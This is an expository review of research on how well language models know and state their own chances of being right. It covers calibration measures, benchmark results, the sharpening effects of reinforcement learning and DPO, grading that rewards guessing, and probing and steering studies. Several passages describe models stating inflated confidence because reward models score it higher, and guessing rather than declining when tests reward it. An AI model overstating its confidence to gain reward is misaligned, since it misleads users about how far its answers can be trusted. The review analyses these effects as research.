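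Adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than it changed AUROC. Without any examples, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. The model could already rank its answers to some extent, and the examples mainly taught it which probabilities to assign to them. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short.

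These were all base models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, asked whether the same holds for chat models. They tested 14 models (15 in a later version) on over 21,000 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using two prompt wordings. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the answer letter it chose. Most models were overconfident, often giving more than 95% to answers that were right only 60% of the time.

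More accurate chat models were not noticeably better calibrated, but their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 in the 14-model version and −0.07 in the 15-model version, neither significantly different from zero. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83 in the 14-model version. The least accurate model, Falcon 7B, had an AUROC of 0.518, barely above chance, while the most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.855. The more capable models resembled System C, whose probabilities rank its answers informatively but are too high.

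Some of this improvement probably comes from higher accuracy. Falcon 7B got 29% of the questions right, so many of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence could have identified in advance. But accuracy does not determine the AUROC, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model SOLAR 10.7B both got about 67% of the questions right and had AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.599.

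A model's number of parameters explains its AUROC less well than its capability does. For the 12 models of known size, the correlation between size and AUROC was 0.58, just at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Meta's Llama 3 8B matched the older Llama 2 70B in accuracy and had a slightly higher AUROC (0.712 against 0.694) with about a ninth of the parameters. Within each generation of Llama, the larger model still did better. Making a model larger is one way to make it more capable, and AUROC tends to rise with capability, but better training can have the same effect.

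Calibration seems to depend even more on how the developer trains the model. Plaut and colleagues tested Llama 3.0 and 3.1, each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The newer models were about as accurate as the older ones of the same size but had much lower calibration error, so neither size nor accuracy can explain the difference.

Plaut and colleagues also tested whether the ranking was useful despite the poor calibration. They let each model decline a question when its confidence was below a threshold, which they set using only 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost c points, and declining earned nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, answering pays when

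p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

so the model should answer above 50% when c is 1 and above about 67% when c is 2. A miscalibrated model can't apply these thresholds directly, which is why the researchers needed the 20 questions. With c at 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2. The weakest models gained the most, but a model with a negative score can get to zero just by declining everything, so a large gain is not in itself evidence of good discrimination.

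The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers ran the open models in compressed form. They couldn't include reasoning models such as o1 because OpenAI did not give access to those models' probabilities. The finding that discrimination improves while calibration doesn't is therefore well supported for chat models up to 2024, but less certain for the reasoning models that followed.

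### Predicting success before answering

P(True) applies to an answer the model has already written. Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether a model could predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. Each model first answered every training question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The researchers then added a small extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict these labels with log loss. P(IK) therefore shows what information training can extract from a model, but not what the model would say about itself without that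 training.

The predictor worked well on new trivia questions. The larger versions were very well calibrated, and the smallest models had higher calibration error than the largest. Other tasks were a stricter test. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model with the predictor trained on trivia alone and with it trained on every listed task except GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
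|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia discriminated well on arithmetic, but only weakly on stories and word problems. Its calibration carried over less well. On arithmetic it ranked questions very accurately, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score of 0.194 was worse than on trivia. Training on arithmetic reduced the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC had little room to rise. On LAMBADA the predictor gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

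The word problems are the fairest test of transfer, because neither predictor trained on them. Training on four tasks instead of one raised the AUROC on these problems from 0.624 to 0.752, but the predictor was still poorly calibrated, going from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

Predictors trained only on trivia generally had higher AUROC on the other tasks as the models grew, and their calibration mostly improved too, except on LAMBADA. This is reasonable evidence that larger models represent their chances of success in a more general way, but even the largest model did much better on tasks it had trained on.

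The predictor also responded sensibly to new information, although it was trained only on bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised that to 78%. For word problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong answer, though the latter also raised it somewhat.

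A predictor could do most of this by estimating how hard a question is for anybody, so the researchers compared the two models mentioned in the first section, which both had 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. They used trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it answered correctly. Model A averaged 46.3% on those questions and 40.8% on the ones that only B got right, while model B averaged 47.7% on its own and 40.9% on A's.

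In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. Model B was better than A at learning to predict B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. For A's successes, both models reached 0.863. An outside model of similar ability could therefore learn to predict a model's successes nearly as well as the model itself could. Both models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's advantage in predicting its own successes grows with scale.

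### What the 2026 figures measure

Current figures for leading models come mostly from tests of whether a model answers and whether it is right. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a set of hard factual questions that lets models decline to answer. The paper argues that the usual accuracy-based tests probably contribute to models' continuing factual errors. The company revised the test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, and reports three main numbers:

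- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which includes those it declined or answered only in part.
- The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

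Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, against 46 for Fable. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published numbers imply the following breakdown, with some rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
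| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable gets more questions right than Gemini, but it also gives over four times as many wrong answers. Gemini does not necessarily have better self-knowledge. Fable would match its results by declining a further 27% of the questions, if about a third of its answers to them would have been right. It would then lose about 9 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. Fable may be unable to identify these questions, or it may detect that its answers are doubtful and give them anyway. The published figures fit both explanations, which call for different remedies.

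These numbers therefore mainly reflect how confident a model has to be before it answers. The net score also depends on knowledge and discrimination, because a model that declines at random loses right answers as well as wrong ones. The hallucination rate is easier to improve without either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. On the same assumption about the net score, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

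None of the three numbers measures calibration, which requires a confidence for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports rarely measure it either. There is therefore much better public evidence on how often the most capable systems decline to answer than on whether their probabilities are right.

Scores on the test have risen fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. The best score is now 54, even though the revised test leaves out questions that models had mastered, which lowered most scores. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the rise, because results on public and private questions agree almost perfectly across 86 models.

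It is much harder to say how much of this progress came from size. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 might have led on accuracy because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. That is plausible, since a larger network can store more facts. But the developers that led on accuracy did not have the lowest hallucination rates. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates when the test launched. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. On the revised test that followed, Google's models had the lowest rates and Anthropic's led on accuracy.

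Changes in training are a more plausible explanation for these shifts than changes in size. Two versions of Grok 4.20 with the same build number had hallucination rates of 22% and 17%, and the revision probably did not change the number of parameters. Many developers do not disclose the size of their models, so Artificial Analysis can plot scores against total parameters only for models whose weights are public. Even among those models, a larger one may also have newer data and different post-training.

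Developers now also have a direct incentive to train models to decline to answer. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. A developer could lower its model's hallucination rate without making the model larger, either by improving the model's self-knowledge or by raising the confidence level required for it to answer.

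## What does post-training do to calibration?

Suppose a base model is asked many times for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. Suppose also that when its answers to a question split this way, the more common one is right 60% of the time. Post-training can change the model's behaviour in three ways. The model may start to answer "Canberra" every time, which raises its sampling confidence to 100%. It may learn to add that it is 95% sure. Or it may learn to answer even when it has little relevant knowledge and "I don't know" would be a better reply. Researchers tend to call all three overconfidence, but they have different causes, and correcting one can leave the others unchanged.

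### Why rewards sharpen a model's answers

In much of today's post-training, a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then maximises the average reward over the answers the model samples. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, this can leave most of the model's probability on a single output. Two possible answers are enough to show why. If π is the probability that the model answers "Canberra", its expected reward is

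0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

The average reward increases linearly with π, the probability of answering "Canberra", so it is highest when π is 100%. The base model's π of 60% gives an average reward of 0.52, while answering "Canberra" every time gives 0.6. Under log loss, the best π would have been 60%. A model can therefore represent the odds exactly and still maximize its reward by always giving the same answer, which makes its sampling confidence 100% on questions that it gets right 60% of the time.

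Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this stops π short of 100%. The usual penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the starting model gives an answer the probability q, and q is also its true chance of being right, the best π satisfies

ln(π/(1 − π)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (2q − 1)/β

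With β at 1/3, a probability of 60% becomes 73% and one of 80% becomes 96%. As β shrinks towards zero, every probability above 50% approaches 100%.

### How much calibration is lost, and can it be restored?

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plots the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer letters closely matched how often those letters were right before reinforcement learning, but no longer did afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots.

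An earlier experiment suggested that the damage might be easy to repair. In 2022, the Anthropic researchers who had tested four sizes of base model also looked briefly at a version that had gone through RLHF. It seemed very badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Temperature is a number that divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities, which are then rescaled to add up to one. At 2.5, a split of 95% to 5% between two answers becomes about 76% to 24%.

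The formula above suggests why adjusting the temperature alone could restore much of the calibration. With β at 1/3, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the sharpened 73% back to 60% and the sharpened 96% to 78%, close to the original 80%. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, not correct answers. Its researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that temperature could not fix.

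Adjusting the temperature did not fully restore calibration in at least one later model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a model trained with DPO. Temperature adjustment reduced the error only to 0.113, whereas further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024. Training on calibration error alone drove the model towards random guessing, an extreme form of System A from the first section, with almost no calibration error but an accuracy of 25%.

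*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from several families on MMLU. It also tested whether the chat format, which separates the user's turns from the assistant's, contributed to miscalibration. The average ECE of the answer probabilities was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt, and 0.22 for the post-trained models in chat format. Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from the training and only a little from the format. Average accuracy rose by about five points.

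In each of the three families, the larger post-trained model had a lower ECE than the smaller one: 0.11 against 0.17 for Llama, 0.14 against 0.24 for Qwen, and 0.25 against 0.42 for Gemma. The base models showed no such consistent pattern. Larger models may lose less calibration in post-training, but three pairs are too few to establish this.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked confidence while training the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less between answers. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse because the model also became more confident in its wrong answers.

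### A supervised repair

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why three popular methods harm calibration. Two of them, GRPO and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compute an "advantage" for each sampled answer, which is how much better its reward was than expected. They raise or lower the answer's probability accordingly. Even a slight advantage, repeated over many updates, can push the probability close to 100%.

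DPO gets there by another route. Its loss is

−ln σ(β ln[r(preferred) / r(rejected)])

where r is an answer's probability divided by its probability in the starting model, and σ is again the logistic function. This is a log loss, but for predicting which answer people prefer and not for predicting text. It depends only on the ratio between the two answers, and it keeps falling as that ratio grows. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that value, predicting a preference with 90% confidence would require training to multiply the odds between the two answers by about 10¹⁹.

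They then trained the released version of Qwen3-4B further in three separate ways, each time using the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they took the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence. For trivia and word problems, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes".

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
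|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training, which uses log loss, restored calibration and improved discrimination. The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both methods lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the confidence any more sensible. Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO before its release, so the experiment can't show how much damage the original reward training did. It does show that supervised training can restore calibration afterwards and that more reward training does not. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the supervised version of a Mistral model was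 better calibrated than the DPO version.

The trivia results show the straight-line reward at work. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The middle groups looked like this:

| Group | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: share right | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 31% | 23% | 0% | 30% |
| Fifth | 46% | 44% | 1% | 44% |
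| Sixth | 64% | 64% | 96% | 67% |
| Seventh | 78% | 81% | 100% | 79% |

GRPO rewarded the model for correctly judging, with a "Yes" or "No", whether its own answer was right. If the answer has a chance q of being right, and the model says "Yes" with probability c, the expected reward is cq + (1 − c)(1 − q). This rises with c when q is above 50% and falls when q is below 50%, so the best c jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 50%. The GRPO model's confidence jumps between the groups that are right 44% and 67% of the time, much as this predicts. Before the extra training, the jump came too early, and the model gave 98% confidence to a group that was right 34% of the time.

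As in System C, sharpening ruined the GRPO model's calibration but left much of the information in its confidence values. Its AUROC on trivia was still 0.869, because tiny differences among values near 0 and 1 preserved much of their order. The supervised model reached 0.908, probably in part because it was trained directly to judge its own work, using examples of its right and wrong answers with the correct verdict on each.

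The choice of supervised examples also mattered. Training on the standard GSM8K solutions cut accuracy on those word problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The repair therefore depended on largely preserving the model's way of reasoning.

### Why models learn to sound sure

A model can also overstate its confidence in words without any change in its answers. In RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested several reward models by scoring the same reply with a high or a low confidence rating attached. All of them gave higher scores when the rating was high, though the difference was much larger for some than for others. A language model trained on such scores can increase its reward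 by stating higher confidence, however likely its answer is to be right. The same paper compared stated confidence before and after RLHF on five sets of questions, including mathematics, science and common misconceptions, and found overconfidence after RLHF on all five.

Base models also state their confidence inaccurately, so post-training is not the only source of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, asked for its confidence as a percentage, and repeated this for all four options. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. The test is harsh because only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that always said 85% would have an ECE of 0.60. But the same base models had an average ECE of only 0.06 when the researchers read their answer probabilities directly.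 Training on text had given them good probabilities without teaching them to state those probabilities on request. Some of the gap may be due to the format, because base models have not learned to follow instructions.

The study's main finding is that post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers put an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn by 16 points when the researchers read the probability of "True", 18 points when models stated a percentage, and 27 points when models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". A model's confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100% on average. Depending on the method, they added up to between 135%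 and 243% for answers in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model implicitly treats an answer it appears to have generated as reliable, since it would otherwise have generated a different one. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The ownership bias also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

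On MMLU, however, the researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn as the model's "own" answers, including ones the model would never have picked. For stated percentages, the question also changed slightly, from whether "your answer" was correct to whether "the answer" was. The result therefore concerns how a model treats an answer that the conversation attributes to it. The pattern did hold for open-ended questions, where the differences averaged 8 to 20 points.

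The finding suggests a simple remedy that requires no training, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowered the ECE on MMLU by between 10 and 26 points on average, depending on the method. But anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will tend to lower its ECE, so the improvement does not show that the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

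### Why grading encourages guessing

A model with accurate self-knowledge may still answer when it should decline, because most tests give it no reason to decline. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximizes the expected score under a binary grader, which gives every reply either 0 or 1 and always gives 0 to "I don't know". An answer's expected score is the model's probability that the answer is right, and at least one possible answer has a probability above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

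Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and declines the rest, so it scores 70. A second model with the same knowledge guesses on the other 30 and gets six right. It scores 76 and ranks higher, despite giving 24 false answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes that rewarding correct answers during training creates the same incentive to guess.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a software fix works. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a passable reply that contains false claims. A language model also grades some of the other tests, and it may occasionally mark a confident wrong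 answer as correct.

The survey shows what the tests reward, but it doesn't prove that they caused any particular model's behaviour. Some evaluators have since moved away from binary grading, as Artificial Analysis did with its net score.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests specify a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above t. Plaut and colleagues scored their chat models the same way, with a penalty of c for a wrong answer, and their threshold of c/(1 + c) equals t when c = t/(1 − t).

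The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which corresponds to a target of about 67%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 70% sure has an expected score of −0.2 for answering, so it should decline, but with a penalty of 2 its expected score is +0.1. The paper also reverses the rule at one point, stating that the model should reply "I don't know" when its chance of being right is greater than the target, rather than smaller.

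Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues would also state the confidence target in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, no single policy can be best for every test, and a model that often abstains will score lower than one that often guesses on some tests and higher on others. They would also add these targets to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, so that a separate hallucination test does not have to outweigh all the others.

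If a model is told to answer only when its confidence exceeds a stated target, an evaluator could check whether its decisions to answer change as they should when the target changes, without asking it for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. To do well at every target, a model needs accurate estimates of its chances of being right, which stating a target does not provide. A model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 99% will still answer when the target is 90%.

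### Conflicting results on reasoning models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that the stated confidence of reasoning models was better calibrated than that of ordinary chat models. The argument about rewards would suggest the opposite, because developers usually train reasoning models with rewards for correct results or on examples from models trained that way. The researchers compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same four networks, each with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

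Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were both right about 72% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.129 and 0.042. The count of 33 should be treated with some caution, because the tables give identical figures on every dataset for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode. If one model's figures were copied from the other's by mistake, six of the comparisons use the wrong model's data.

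The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself. Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's chains of thought on TriviaQA and asked for its answer and confidence again. Removing the part where the model discussed its own confidence raised the ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the parts where it considered other answers or backtracked raised it to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning. Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this style of reasoning. The ECE of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Considering alternatives apparently gives a model evidence about its own reliability that it can use when it states its confidence.

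*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that stated confidence was better calibrated on mathematics and science. But reasoning models hardly ever declined to answer the factual questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Model group | Chat model: questions declined | Reasoning model, supervised | Reasoning model, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
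| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | not tested | 81 |

The prompts asked for a "best guess", so some of the difference may reflect how closely the models followed instructions. The chat models nevertheless declined questions they were likely to get wrong. When the smaller reasoning models answered questions that the same-size chat model had declined, they were right only 2% to 4% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 was right on 11% of the questions that its chat counterpart had declined.

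The two studies measured different things. Yoon and colleagues required an answer and a confidence for every question, so their results can't show whether a model would have declined. Zeng and colleagues counted refusals and, for the factual questions, calculated ECE only on those a model attempted. If a model stops declining hard questions, those questions therefore count towards its ECE. This does not fully explain the difference, because even on questions that both kinds of model attempted, the smaller reasoning models were no better calibrated than the chat models, and most were worse. DeepSeek's R1 was better, with an ECE of 0.317 against 0.496.

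One pair of models appears in both studies, and the results went in opposite directions:

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72% | 0.129 | 5% | 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.042 | 7% | 0.702 |

The prompts differed, but the difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55% on TriviaQA. That causes little calibration error on questions the model usually gets right, but it guarantees a large error on those it nearly always gets wrong. So its better calibration on TriviaQA depended partly on the questions, as System A's did.

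Higher accuracy also accounts for part of the calibration gain that Zeng and colleagues report in mathematics. On competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 10% of the time with an ECE of 0.752, and R1-Distill was right 66% of the time with an ECE of 0.240. If both models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence was about 85% and 90% respectively, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose. R1-Distill's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

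Training a model to reason does not have to make it less willing to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier results in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined to answer more often. The effect may depend on what else developers reward, which they seldom disclose.

Overconfidence is still a problem in reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the confidences these models state cluster in a narrow range, which makes them harder to correct with later training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, which needs its own training. Such a reward indeed gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, but the results of Yoon and colleagues suggest that a model can get better at this as a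 side effect of learning to reconsider its answers.

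## Does a model that overstates its confidence still hold the better estimate inside?

A model that states 95% confidence on questions it gets right half the time may have no better estimate, or it may have one internally that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers investigate this by using probes to read the model's activations. They also steer the model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its activations as it runs, then check whether its output changes.

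### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar ran the most direct test in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and three kinds of prompt:

- The correctness prompt asked for a worked solution and did not mention confidence.
- The confidence prompt asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve it.
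- The joint prompt asked for a rating and then a solution.

The model's accuracy on each question was its share of right answers over 50 attempts. A probe, here a weighted sum of activations, was trained to predict that share from the activations at the end of the correctness prompt, before the model had written anything. In the Qwen base model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy. Another probe, trained on the confidence prompt, predicted the rating the model would state. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its target, and the confidence probe up to 85%.

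A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, so the cosine of the angle between two probes measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer (each successive stage of the network's computation). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but fails to use it when generating its stated confidence.

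They also tested whether they could control the stated confidence rating. They had each model rate the same questions under 11 different instructions, from very cautious to confident, and subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ones. Adding the resulting pattern to Mistral's activations on mathematics problems raised its average rating from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 23%. Qwen's ratings changed less, and its average on TruthfulQA only ranged from 53% to 64%. Patterns taken from base models also worked on the post-trained versions, so post-training had not removed whatever these patterns act on.

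Finally, the researchers combined the two tools. For each new mathematics problem, they used the probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then steered the model by the amount that would, on average, produce a confidence rating that matched this estimate.

| Model | ECE of ratings without steering | ECE with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
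| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes the improvement as 4- to 7-fold, but its figures give a wider range. The comparison also favours steering, because the researchers used questions with known accuracy to correct the probe's estimates but not the unsteered ratings.

The experiment shows that a good estimate can be read out of the model with a probe and that the model's stated rating can be pushed up or down. But the researchers themselves used the estimate to adjust the rating. They could have achieved much the same by replacing the model's rating with the probe's, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself could have used the estimate.

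### How much the angle shows

The near-right angle between the probes is weak evidence that the model computes accuracy and confidence separately. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Probes at right angles can also give nearly the same reading. Suppose two activations, a and b, each carry the model's chance of being right plus independent noise with a ninth of the signal's variance. A probe that reads only a and a probe that reads only b are at right angles, but their readings have a correlation of 0.9.

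Miao and Ungar anticipated a version of this objection and compared groups of ten directions instead of single ones. The directions that best predicted accuracy explained less than 6% of the variance in stated confidence, and vice versa. This is better evidence that the two signals differ. But any model whose stated confidence hardly tracks its accuracy should give a similar result, whatever the cause, because a probe that predicts one quantity well can't also predict another that barely correlates with it. The result therefore mostly reflects the mismatch between confidence and accuracy and doesn't explain it.

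When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When a joint prompt had it solve the problem and rate its confidence in one pass, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were largely opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model's effort on a hard problem is mistaken for confidence.

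The details make this explanation doubtful. The joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. The two extreme values also come from different layers (21 and 15). Both come from comparing differences between group averages, not probe weights, so one can be +0.26 even though the probes' cosine never reaches 0.04. The result may show that also asking for a solution changes how the model represents its confidence. It does not contradict Yoon and colleagues, who found that stated confidence improved when models reasoned before giving it.

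### Where the stated rating comes from

If a model's confidence rating ignores the information inside the model, the rating must come from somewhere else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the rating through Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions. In the prompts, a line break followed the model's answer, and a later colon marked where the model had to give its rating. The model might work out its confidence at the colon, or it might already have stored an evaluation at the line break. At each point, a language model can draw only on the text so far, so anything stored at the line break was there before the model reached the request for a rating.

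Several experiments suggested that the model stored its confidence before it produced the rating. Steering at the line break moved the rating up or down, while steering at the next token did nothing. Copying the activations at the line break from a question where the model was unsure into one where it was confident lowered the rating, even though the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed the ratings no more than a control test did. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, roughly twice the rate in the control. With a longer prompt this had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the many tokens in between.

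The stored evaluation contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Those probabilities explained only 10% of the variance in the model's ratings, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. But the ratings were slightly less accurate than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

This differs from Miao and Ungar's result. Gemma's ratings came from an evaluation of the answer and carried information about whether it was right. The models in the other study had to rate themselves before there was an answer to evaluate, which may partly explain why their ratings followed accuracy so poorly. At several positions in Gemma where steering had no effect on the rating, probes could still detect whether the answer was correct. A probe can therefore find information in a network that doesn't contribute to its output.

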